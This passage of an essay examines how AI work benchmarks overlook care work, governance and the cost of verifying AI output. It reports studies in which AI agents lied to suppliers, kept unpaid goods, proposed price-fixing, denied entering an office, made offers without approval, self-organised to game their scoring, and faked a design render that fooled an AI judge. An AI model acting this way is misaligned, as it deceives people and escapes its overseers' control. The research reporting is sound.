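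Fisher and Tronto divide care into four phases. Suppose a hospital patient has stopped eating. Someone has to notice the untouched meals and decide that they matter, which Tronto calls "caring about." Someone has to take responsibility and decide what to do, perhaps offering softer food and finding a person to sit with him ("taking care of"). Someone then helps him eat ("care-giving"). Finally, the patient responds by eating or pushing the spoon away ("care-receiving"). Tronto counts the patient's response as part of care because only that response can show whether the carers understood the need and met it.

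A benchmark could include the task of writing a nutrition plan for this patient. The AI would read in the prompt that he isn't eating, so it wouldn't have to notice this itself. The plan would cover some of the second phase. Nobody would feed him, and another nurse would grade the plan by reading it.

### Why prices miss it

Part of the problem comes from GDP, which GDPval is named after. National accountants draw a "production boundary" around the activities that count toward GDP, and unpaid household services fall outside it. If a woman washes and dresses her father every morning, her work adds nothing to GDP. If she hires an aide to do it, GDP goes up, although her father gets much the same help.

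Economists can identify such work with the third-person test, which the economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934. Under this test, an unpaid activity is productive if a household could pay someone else to do it, so washing a father counts but watching a film doesn't. Folbre applies the same idea to the American Time Use Survey. In 2023, Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 3.56 hours a day on paid work and related activities. They spent 3.25 hours on housework, shopping and looking after people, or 3.59 hours if volunteering, civic and religious activities are included. Unpaid work therefore takes about as much time as paid work, though much of it, such as mowing the lawn, is not care in the narrow sense.

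On the other hand, time-use surveys mostly record what people are actively doing, so they undercount time on call. A parent who reads while a toddler sleeps in the next room is on call, because they can't leave the house. In an earlier study, when Folbre and a colleague counted this kind of supervision and also changed some of the prices used to value unpaid work, their estimate of what that work would have added to GDP in 2010 almost doubled.

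The latest revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, still excludes unpaid household services. In a draft that Folbre quotes, the responsible working group explains that including them would not necessarily make the accounts more useful for macroeconomic policy, and writes that the exclusion is "not a denial of the relevance of the services." Statisticians can instead report household production in a separate "satellite" account. In the American version, household production fell from about 34% of the combined total in 1965 to 22% in 2019, largely because women moved into paid jobs.

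Folbre, who had a small unpaid advisory role in the revision, thinks the group drew the boundary too strictly. The group's reason is fair for a statistic that central banks use to manage demand, but much weaker for ranking kinds of work by importance. OpenAI picked its sectors by their share of GDP and its occupations by total wages, so its benchmark adopted the same boundary by default.

Putting a price on unpaid care doesn't fully solve the problem. The usual methods base its value on the cost of a replacement worker, the carer's potential earnings elsewhere, or the price of a comparable service. All three depend on market wages, and the American satellite account typically values every hour at the wage of a general housekeeper, one of the worst-paid jobs in the country. Folbre also points out that this valuation is circular. The care families provide for free reduces demand for paid care,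 which holds down carers' wages and therefore the value that statisticians assign to the unpaid work.

Care also tends to pay badly when it is a job. Folbre (2015), in *Informal and Formal, Unpaid and Underpaid*, revisits "The Wages of Virtue," a study she did with Paula England and Michelle Budig in about 2002. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same Americans over many years. Their fixed-effects analysis in effect compared each person's pay in a care job with that person's pay in other jobs. Most care occupations paid less, even after a long list of further controls, and lasting personal traits such as ambition can't explain the difference because the comparison is within the same person. Two later studies of British data found similar results, although Folbre notes some skepticism in them.

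This kind of comparison can't rule out that people accept lower pay because they find care rewarding. But the cause makes little difference to a benchmark. GDPval multiplies hours by the median wage, so an hour of care is priced below an hour of equally demanding work elsewhere. I expect this to matter less than the zero price on unpaid care, because a pay penalty only reduces an occupation's weight, and registered nurses are numerous enough to make the list anyway.

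### Nurses without nursing

GDPval includes registered nurses and social workers, and Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate how representative each task was. But for these occupations, as for the others, the benchmark excludes work such as physical tasks and conversation.

Those exclusions remove part of an order clerk's job, but they remove most of the care from nursing and social work. Turning a patient in bed is physical work. Sensing that a quiet child is frightened takes tacit knowledge, and asking the child about it is communication. The fact that a particular patient skips her pills when her daughter is away is information about an identifiable person. Written work can remain, such as a care plan or an assessment based on an invented case. These tasks are still worth testing, since a bad care plan can hurt someone, but a model could beat experienced nurses on all of them and the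 results would not show how it deals with a patient.

GDPval's method of estimating savings also suits work on documents better than work with people. In one scenario, an expert asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it, asks again if it isn't good enough, and does the work unaided if no attempt succeeds. A bad draft wastes some of the expert's time, but a bad attempt at calming a confused patient has already affected the patient before anyone can review it, and the next attempt starts with someone who is more upset.

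Lists of work activities can also leave out care. The 18 activities that Hua and colleagues drew from O*NET don't include it. They also set a minimum level of job preparation, which removed 6,185 of 18,796 task statements. The lowest level they kept usually requires a year or two of training. Home care aides often start after a few weeks, so the cutoff very probably removed their tasks.

Nurses pass the cutoff, but the list splits their work across several categories. Hua and colleagues merged a cluster of 93 clinical, surgical and nursing-support tasks into "procedure execution," and other parts of care fit under advising, teaching or coordination. For procedure execution, they recommend checking that the work product documents the required steps, any deviations, decisions to escalate and the final state. A nurse could meet all of these requirements and still leave the patient terrified.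 These choices are reasonable for a list meant for knowledge work, but because it has no category for care, anyone who uses it to look for gaps in a benchmark won't find that care is missing.

### What robots and language models leave over

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates how much American work today's robots could perform, and combines this with a measure of what language models could help with. About 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to robots or language models. The rest are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack.

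The study's other figures give a rough idea of how that remainder divides. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, reports that physical tasks take up 46% of working time and that robots can do 74% of them under some conditions. That is 34% of working time, which leaves about 12% as physical work robots can't do. Since 20% of working time is exposed to neither robots nor language models, at least 8% must be non-physical work exposed to neither. Presumably this is mostly interpersonal work, which includes selling and negotiating as well as care, so the 8% isn't an estimate of how much care there is.

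"Exposed" is also a weak condition, since it requires only that a robot can do the task somewhere, perhaps only on a factory line built for it. Anthropic finds robots cost-competitive with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. Nursing barely meets even the weak condition, because robots can do little of the work even in highly controlled environments. Nurses still passed GDPval's test for digital occupations, so a reader who saw only the GDPval list could easily misunderstand what they do.

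### Written answers and a toddler with a knife

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports a small, direct test of whether good written answers carry over to situations where someone vulnerable is in the room. The five latest generally available Claude models each faced six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and while controlling a simulated robot.

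The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions of the scenarios, but they did much worse when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates don't estimate how often a household robot would do such things. But given the large gap between the two settings, they conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be in a physical setting.

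They trace many of the failures to models not understanding their surroundings, which fits Tronto's first phase well. A written scenario describes what is in the room, but a model controlling a robot has to detect it. The model may correctly state that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to recognize that it is handing a knife to a toddler.

But the experiment tests only a small part of care, because it involves no real child who responds and no relationship that lasts from one day to the next. The weakness may also be temporary. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point to rapid recent progress by general-purpose models in robotics, including one that beat specialized robot-control models at handling objects. Better perception could remove many of these failures without making the models better at the later phases of care.

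### Can a score capture care?

There is a good case that care can be assessed. Noticing distress, explaining a diagnosis and calming someone down are abilities, and some people are better at them than others. If care produces health, education and well-being, as Folbre argues, researchers can measure those results even when they have no price. Tronto also thinks people can judge care by asking how well its four phases fit together. Care is likely to be worse when the person who plans it is far from the patient and never hears how it went, and an assessor could check for that.

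The first difficulty in scoring care work is choosing whose judgment to use. Tronto gives the example of a volunteer who delivers a hot meal to a woman with limited mobility. The volunteer has other clients waiting, and feeding the woman would be quicker, but she would rather feed herself. Feeding her would score higher on meals delivered per hour but lower on respect for her dignity.

Asking the person who receives care isn't enough to measure its value. An unconscious patient can't give an opinion, but a nurse who turns him to prevent bedsores is surely caring for him. Someone with dementia may be content but dangerously dehydrated. If AI systems were scored on recipients' ratings, developers might also train them to flatter, because flattery earns good ratings. A useful score would have to combine what the recipient says with what happens to them, and the two will sometimes conflict.

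The relationship itself is harder to score. Folbre argues that unpaid carers often have emotional attachments and skills specific to one person, which can make them more "productive" than a paid substitute. Children who move between unstable foster homes can suffer lasting harm even if each home provides competent care. A benchmark averages a model's scores over separate tasks that usually start with no shared history, while a relationship develops between two parties over months. Researchers could study how particular people fare with a particular AI system over that time, but the findings would be about those pairings, and a single score for the model would hide the differences between them.

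A patient who has just received a cancer diagnosis may want the nurse on duty in the room even when an AI system explains the treatment options more accurately than the nurse would. This may be true even if the AI answers every question, never hurries her and leaves her with a better understanding of her situation than the nurse would have.

The patient may want two separate things, information and company. If so, a test that rates the AI's explanation higher is correct about the information, and the hospital can use the AI to explain and free the nurse to sit with her. But the two may be hard to separate. She may admit that she is confused only because the nurse, who has looked after her all week, sees it in her face. She may also want to hear the news from somebody who will be there tomorrow.

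The right reading probably varies between patients, and one way to find out is to imagine replacing the nurse with a friendly stranger. If the patient would be just as content, company is a separate service that someone else could provide. If she wouldn't, part of what she wants is this nurse. Her preference could also change as people get used to AI, and Anthropic's robot study lists preferences among the barriers to automation, alongside price, capability and regulation. In either case, neither she nor a grader comparing two written explanations would be mistaken about the quality of the explanation, because they are judging different things, but the score includes only the grader's judgment.

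## Governance: deciding what should be done and by whose authority

Governance means deciding what a group will do, under which rules and by whose authority, and keeping its members coordinated. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to explain diagnoses so that nurses can spend more time sitting with patients. Someone has to decide whether the change is worth making, what the AI may tell patients before they see a doctor, and who can overrule the AI. Someone also has to get doctors, nurses and lawyers to work by the new rules.

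Administration means carrying out a plan that others have settled, as when a clerk draws up the nurses' new rota. Accountability concerns who has to answer for the result, for instance if the AI tells a patient something false. Governing and administering can be hard to separate, since whoever draws up the rota also decides who works at Christmas.

Firms and public bodies get their authority from different sources. A company's shareholders elect a board, which appoints managers and limits what they can spend. A city council gets its powers from the law, and voters elect its members. Its decisions bind even people who voted against it, who can't leave as easily as a shareholder can sell shares.

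### What the prompt has already decided

Suppose a benchmark task is to write a two-page memo comparing three warehouse sites, with rents and drive times attached. Before the AI reads the prompt, somebody has already decided that the company needs a warehouse, that these three sites are the candidates, that rent and drive time matter more than the neighbors' objections to trucks, and what form the answer should take. The remaining work is analysis, though it may be difficult. The survey *Work Agents* includes this arrangement in its general description of delegated work, in which the task specifies the objective, constraints, resources, permissions and conditions for completion.

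In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) define a task's technical difficulty as how hard it is once someone has supplied the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. A task is organizationally difficult when the worker has to get those things from other people. Giving a patient a routine dose of medication is technically simple, but a nurse can't do it until a physician has ordered the dose and a pharmacist has checked it.

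The team had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks and look for six organizational conditions, including scattered information, conflicting interests and divided authority. According to their papers, only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) include any of the six, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include none. The authority condition appeared in 27, but in 11 of those it was a written policy that the agent had to follow, which is closer to administration than to governance.

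These counts rely on what the papers state, so they can miss an approval step that a benchmark includes but its paper doesn't mention. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, which builds the kind of benchmark they recommend. The researchers concede that holding the organization constant can be essential for isolating technical skill. By their count, one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 claimed an organizational condition, compared with a third of those from 2026, so the field is moving in the direction they recommend.

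### Working out the context

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI shortened GDPval prompts to test whether a model could work out for itself what to do and where to get the inputs. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts. Patwardhan and colleagues tested only that model, on an earlier version of the public tasks, so the win rates aren't comparable with the published ones. The experiment also didn't test governance, because GPT-5 had to work out how to reach a goal that someone else had chosen.

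Hua and Lian (2026) tested newer models in *WorkWorlds*, a simulated company that they built before writing any tasks for it. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when they worked in an environment that an expert had prepared for the task, and 68.0% when they got everything that the employee in that job could see.

Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, kept 18 customer-service tasks the same and changed who held the knowledge and the power to act. In one setting, a single simulated assistant held both, and the agent knew this. In another, six role-holders shared them, and none announced what they could do. All four OpenAI models did worse with the six role-holders than with the single assistant, although the difference was statistically clear for only two. The newest, GPT-5.6 Sol, did best, with a success rate of 65%, and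 its 11-point drop could be due to chance.

Newer models were better at finding the information they needed. Across the four models, which made 54 attempts each, failures in which the agent never obtained a necessary fact fell from 37 to 10. Some of these failures may have been caused by the simulated role-holders, who could give wrong answers. The setup was also harder than most offices, because nobody referred the agent to a colleague.

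*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to discover even its task from an employee's mail, chats and files. But it computes the expected outcomes from the simulated workplace's records and rules, so the right thing to do is already settled and the agent only has to find it.

### Running a business

An agent that runs a whole business has more to decide. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI starts with $500 and operates a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers who may cheat it and deals with refund requests. Its score is its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than the older Opus 5 made. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon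 Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, or four times the best AI result, but nobody tested this by having a person play.

The models made some of that money in ways an owner might have forbidden. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a competitive version of the test in which Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could break American antitrust law, and later proposed similar arrangements anyway. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655.

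When an AI ignores a refund request, its bank balance shows only the money saved. In a real firm, a manager or a board could discover this and stop it, but Vending-Bench 2 has no colleagues, managers or approvals, as Barres, Barton and colleagues point out. The AI also has no say in what the business is for. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had no say in this either in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial in which it ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The prompt called Claude the owner but gave it the task of generating profits.

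In Andon Labs' later *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up real companies and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Plenty of sound businesses lose money in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence of bad management. But Astra's first place shows that a ranking by short-term profit can favor an agent that does very little.

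Profit gives these tests a ready-made score. A city government has no equivalent measure, which may be one reason the simulations are of shops and companies. Time is another obstacle. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a simulation platform for groups of agents, argues that exam-like evaluations lasting minutes or hours are poorly suited to systems that will run for weeks or months.

### A workday among colleagues

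The most direct test of whether AI agents respect other people's authority is *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026), which puts an agent in a job at a small simulated organization for one day. It contains 100 such days covering 60 occupations, and AI models play the 482 coworkers, who have their own roles, powers and goals. The team describes ORGWorld, an anonymous conference submission with a similar aim, as giving colleagues lines written in advance. The technical work in *CoworkerBench* is deliberately easy, and much of the grading concerns what the agent may decide, promise or share.

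In one task, the agent is the programming director of a TV station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and told everyone who needed to know. In two of three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed, although the advertiser's contract in the agent's files showed that the offer needed approval. In one of those attempts, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

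Astra, the best agent overall, solved 84% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50% in all three. On average, the 11 models passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 74.9% of the checks on respecting authority and ownership. More reasoning cut their failures to act by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%.

These failure rates probably overstate how often an agent would overstep in an ordinary office, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed at least once. Professionals also struggled when they did some of the same workdays, most of them with an AI assistant. The average agent scored about the same as the professionals on discretion and fairness, and 21 percentage points higher on the other organizational checks. The comparison favors the agents, because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a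 clock that ran at eight times normal speed.

Across nine models, success on CoworkerBench had a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index of general capability, so more capable models mostly do this kind of work better. For keeping confidences, the correlation across 15 models was only 0.30, but that figure rests on 36 checks, the ones on which human reviewers and the AI judge agreed least.

The researchers also gave five models records of the workdays, without the list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled each day well. In all 30 readings of the two days with the unapproved offer, the answer was yes. In 19 of them, the models described the offer and approved of it, and Claude Fable 5.2 wrote that the slot was the programming director's to schedule. Carelessness can't explain those 19 readings, because they disagreed with the researchers about whose decision the offer was.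 The benchmark relies on people to settle the disagreement. They decided what each task required and reviewed one another's decisions.

### Skill and authority

Tests like these can show whether AI is good at governing, and the evidence so far is mixed. Agents often overstep but can be very good at coordinating. Barres, Barton and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident that shows both, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without authorization, about 1,200 agents organized themselves through a message board to game how they were scored, which led to a breach of Hugging Face's systems.

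Whether AI *may* govern is a separate matter. One can argue that no test could settle it:

1. Governing a group includes making decisions that bind members who would have chosen differently.
2. Being good at making decisions doesn't by itself give anyone the right to make binding ones.
3. That right comes from a grant, such as an election, an appointment or a contract.
4. A benchmark score is evidence only of how good the decisions are.

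It follows that an AI with a perfect score would have no authority until somebody granted it some.

The second premise is familiar from any office, where a junior employee may see the best course of action and still need a manager's approval to take it. The third is easier to dispute, because one could argue that competence itself confers authority, and that people ought to follow someone whose decisions would serve them better than their own. But two AI systems may have the same high score and propose different plans. The group can follow only one, so something other than the score has to determine which. The same problem arises whenever a new model overtakes the last one.

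When a civil service appoints whoever comes first in an exam, the winner's authority comes from the law that requires the appointment, even though it can seem to come from the score.

A more practical objection is that people already let algorithms decide things. Banks let software approve loans, and cities let it time traffic lights. If that is acceptable, requiring a grant of authority may seem like a formality that everyone stopped observing long ago.

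Delegating a decision is itself an exercise of authority. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Andon Labs signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and gave an AI agent named Mona the budget and full operating authority. Mona could run the café because the company that held the lease chose to let it. Skill alone would not have entitled it to run that café or any other. The authority granted can also be much narrower. In the simulated company of *MiniCorp* (2026), agents raise proposals each week, a chief executive reviews them, and only approved decisions take effect.

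Barres, Barton and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends partly on who has the relevant knowledge. A chief executive who approves all of the AI agents' proposals because there is no time to study them keeps formal authority, but the agents gain real authority without anyone having to grant it. None of the 27 prominent benchmarks that include authority represents real authority, so they can't be used to track this shift.

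### A better city budget

Suppose an AI system drafts a better city budget than the council does, and analysts who don't know which draft is which prefer the AI's nine times out of ten.

In most cases, calling the AI's draft "better" would hide a choice about priorities. The AI might pay for earlier road repairs by closing a swimming pool that few people use but those few depend on. To prefer its draft, the analysts would have to decide how much the pool matters compared with the roads, which is a decision residents elected the council to make. If the analysts used a scoring rubric with fixed weights, whoever set the weights would have made that decision before the AI started work.

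The case is harder when the AI's draft is better by everyone's standards, including those of the council members who wrote the other draft. The council then has every reason to adopt it, and members who refuse out of pride are governing badly and leaving everybody with worse roads. Even so, the draft has no force until they vote for it, just as a better draft from a retired accountant would have none. Residents can elect other members. If the law allows it, those members could even pass a rule that the AI's draft takes effect every year unless the council objects.

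That rule would grant real authority. How much control the council keeps depends on whether its members can still follow the draft well enough to notice a cut they would have refused. If they can't, they won't know when to use their veto.

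## Verification: checking whether work is right

Verification means finding out whether a finished piece of work is correct and fit for use. A council that can veto a budget drafted by an AI has to be able to tell a sound draft from one that only looks sound. The sums may be wrong, or they may be right but the budget unfit for use because it leaves out a pension payment due in March.

Producing work and verifying it are separate activities, though they often require the same knowledge. *Work Agents* distinguishes execution, in which an agent acts on files and records, from verification, in which a program, a person or another AI model compares evidence of the result with the task's requirements. Fitness for use is a slightly higher standard than meeting those requirements, because whoever wrote them may also have forgotten something, such as the pension payment.

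Grading a benchmark is much like verification, but it can tolerate mistakes that verification can't. A grader who wrongly passes ten deliverables and wrongly fails ten others still gets the right average score, but an engineer who wrongly approves ten bridges can't make up for it by rejecting ten sound ones. Graders for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also have a professional's version to compare with, while someone who checks real work usually has only the work itself. Verification ends with a verdict on one piece of work, but overseeing an AI system continues as long as the system runs and includes being able to stop it.

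Economic-value benchmarks mostly test how well a model produces work. Verification happens afterward, and the score doesn't include the effort it takes. Grading one model on GDPval's public tasks takes 1,980 expert comparisons, or about a year of full-time work. GPT-5 produced its deliverables for those tasks in roughly 50 hours of computing.

### When checking is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 works. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but a reader can check it one step at a time, because each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

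A computer can also check a proof if someone writes it as code for a proof assistant such as Lean. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, points out in *Lean* (2026) that the software's trusted core, the kernel, is small, and that people can export a proof and check it independently. They therefore don't need to trust the proof's author or the rest of the software.

A market forecast is harder to check than to write. An analyst or an AI system can argue in an hour that copper will probably cost more in a year. A reviewer can check the data and the arithmetic, but nobody will know whether the forecast was right until the year is over. Even then, one outcome proves little. An analyst who gave a 70% chance of a rise may have judged the odds well even if the price fell. Telling skill from luck takes dozens of forecasts, and by then the market may have changed.

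Most office work falls between these extremes, and one document can contain both kinds of claim. Suppose a legal memo cites a court ruling against a contract clause. A colleague can look up the ruling in minutes. If the memo instead states that no court has ruled against the clause, the colleague has to repeat the search, which may take as long as the first one.

Checking also has to be repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to know whether it is reliable has to reconstruct it. A paper with 50 careful readers can therefore take far more time to check than to write.

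### What review does to the time saved

GDPval provides numbers for a rough estimate of how much checking matters. On its 220 public tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, by their own validated estimates, while GPT-5 needed about four and a half. That makes GPT-5 about 90 times faster, but this naive figure ignores whether anyone could use the result.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the time for a more realistic procedure, in which an expert tries the model once and fixes the result if necessary. The model's working time, M, and the expert's review time, R, occur on every task. With probability w, the draft is good enough and the work is finished. Otherwise the expert discards it and does the whole task by hand, which takes the human time, H. This gives

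expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Review took 109 minutes on average, and GPT-5's win rate in this analysis was 39%. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. An unaided expert takes 404 minutes, so the speedup is 1.12 times instead of 90 times.

The table applies the same M, R and H to other win rates. The 60% and 74% rows use GPT-5.2 Pro's later scores, without and with ties. They assume that GPT-5.2 Pro takes as long as GPT-5 and that its work is no quicker to review.

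| Share of drafts good enough (w) | Expected minutes | Speed compared with unaided expert |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 467 | 0.87 times |
| 28% (break-even) | 404 | 1.00 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12 |
| 60% (GPT-5.2 Pro, wins only) | 275 | 1.47 |
| 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, wins and ties) | 219 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 114 | 3.56 |

Setting the expected time equal to H gives a break-even point of w = (M + R)/H, or 0.28. Below that, the expert loses more time reviewing bad drafts than the good ones save. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because each draft still takes 109 minutes to review. An instantaneous model (M = 0) would raise that limit only to 3.7.

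Asking the model to try again doesn't change the break-even point. Each attempt takes M + R and has the same chance of saving H, so if the first attempt isn't worth making, neither is the second. Repeated attempts only enlarge the gain or loss. With no limit on attempts, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would speed up the work 1.39 times, while GPT-4o would more than double the time it takes. They add that this understates the models' benefit, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure. But the formula may also favor the models, because it treats attempts as independent, and a model that has failed a task once may well fail it again.

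Other assumptions also make AI look slower than it would be in practice. The 39% counts only drafts that graders preferred to the professional's, so the formula has the expert redo drafts that were just as good. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar," and a manager might have used many of those. The formula also assumes that nobody checks human work. If a supervisor spent 109 minutes checking each task the expert did by hand, including the redone ones, the gain would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

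The review time could be too high or too low. It comes from graders who had to rank several deliverables and justify their ranking, which takes longer than accepting or rejecting one. But they also had a professional's version to compare against, which makes faults easier to see.

### When the reviewer misses something

The formula's most important assumption is that the reviewer never misses a bad draft. One can drop it by adding two quantities that are not in the GDPval paper: a detection rate d, the share of bad drafts that the reviewer catches, and a loss L, the average cost of a missed fault in minutes of work. The extended formula is

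expected cost = M + R + (1 − w)(dH + (1 − d)L)

A bad draft now leads to redoing the task with probability d, and otherwise to the loss. Setting d to 1 gives the original formula.

Suppose that fixing a missed fault takes ten times as long as the original task, and that the reviewer catches 90% of bad drafts. At GPT-5's win rate, the expected time is 582 minutes, which is longer than the expert would take without the model. The reviewer would have to catch 98% of bad drafts to break even. At a win rate of 74%, catching 80% is enough, so a better model can make up for a less careful reviewer, provided its remaining faults are no harder to spot.

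A firm may not notice these losses. If it counts only working hours, and missed faults affect customers or another department, careless review looks efficient. A reviewer who misses half of GPT-5's bad drafts appears to work 1.71 times as fast as an unaided expert, compared with 1.12 times for one who misses none.

L is an average, so rare catastrophes can dominate it. In GDPval's follow-up, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, as a wrong diagnosis would be. If each missed catastrophe took 200 hours to repair, that 3% alone would add six hours to L. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

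The extension is still crude. It leaves out the rejection of good work by reviewers and the losses from faults in human work. It also treats the detection rate as fixed, although people can choose how hard to look. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which detection depends on effort and each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last. The worker decides whether to delegate and how carefully to check, weighing the effort against their own loss from a failure, which may be much smaller than the employer's.

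In this model, a small difference in skill at spotting errors can lead one worker to check everything and another to check nothing. Improving the AI can also leave the employer worse off. As errors become rarer, workers gain less from looking for them, so some stop looking and the remaining errors get through. Huang and colleagues derive this without assuming that anyone is lazy or overconfident, but the result is theoretical, and how often it happens in real workplaces is an open question.

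### Work that looks right

The detection rate can also fall because bad work starts to look better. The Center for AI Safety saw this when it built an automated judge to replace the Remote Labor Index's human evaluators. The judge, an AI agent, opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center calibrated the judge on four older systems, adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about as many projects as human evaluators had, which was 3.3% across the four systems combined.

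The same judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%. It accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 8.33%. The judge's acceptance rates were about 2.9 and 2.3 times the human rates. On 240 projects, that means roughly 43 acceptances for GPT-5.5 instead of 15.

The judge still ranked the models well. It placed both new models far above the older ones, and its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. It is therefore useful for comparing models, but not for a client deciding whether to pay for a particular floor plan.

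GPT-5.5's attempt at a bathroom redesign shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted realistic pictures of the new room. Designers normally build a 3D model and render the pictures from it, so the pictures show what would fit. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Its picture looked good because an image generator had made it without using the 3D model.

To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file and compare its geometry with the picture. This takes skill with professional software that AI agents still lack, whether they are doing the work or judging it. The Center for AI Safety gives this as the deeper reason for the overestimates. The calibration probably contributed too, because when nearly every deliverable is a plain failure, matching the total is weak evidence of how a judge will treat a polished one.

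OpenAI's experimental grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the experts' 71% agreement with each other. But Patwardhan and colleagues measured this on models from 2025, and the grader may be less reliable on newer ones. The Remote Labor Index's judge also looked accurate until the models improved.

Automated tests of computer code can be wrong in the same direction. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model gets credit for a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the problems. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

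That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, without knowing which changes came from people, and approved only 68%. The researchers therefore divided each AI system's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other features or failed to solve the problem.

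These were models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and none of them had a chance to revise its work after feedback, as a human programmer would. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark because this one is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions have ended up in training data. The benchmark's tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in the maintainers' experiment, with one clear case among the 27 problems they checked for it.

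### The argument that verification becomes scarce

If producing work keeps getting cheaper and reviewing it doesn't, review will make up a growing share of the cost. With a model that never fails, review would already take 96% of the time, based on the GDPval figures. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that people's capacity to check AI output and take responsibility for it has replaced intelligence as the limit on growth.

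In their model, every task has two costs. The cost to automate it is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify it is an expert's wage multiplied by the feedback latency and divided by the expert's experience. Feedback latency is the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for an error in a computer program and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of verification because a seasoned investor can recognize a bad deal early, but verification gets more expensive if experts' wages rise faster than their speed.

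Computing power appears only in the first formula, so progress in AI lowers the cost of doing a task but doesn't directly lower the cost of checking it. Catalini and colleagues expect a growing number of tasks to be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone." Competition pushes firms to use AI for these tasks anyway, and unchecked faults accumulate. Fewer people may also be able to check the work, because people learn to recognize bad work by doing the routine jobs that AI is taking over.

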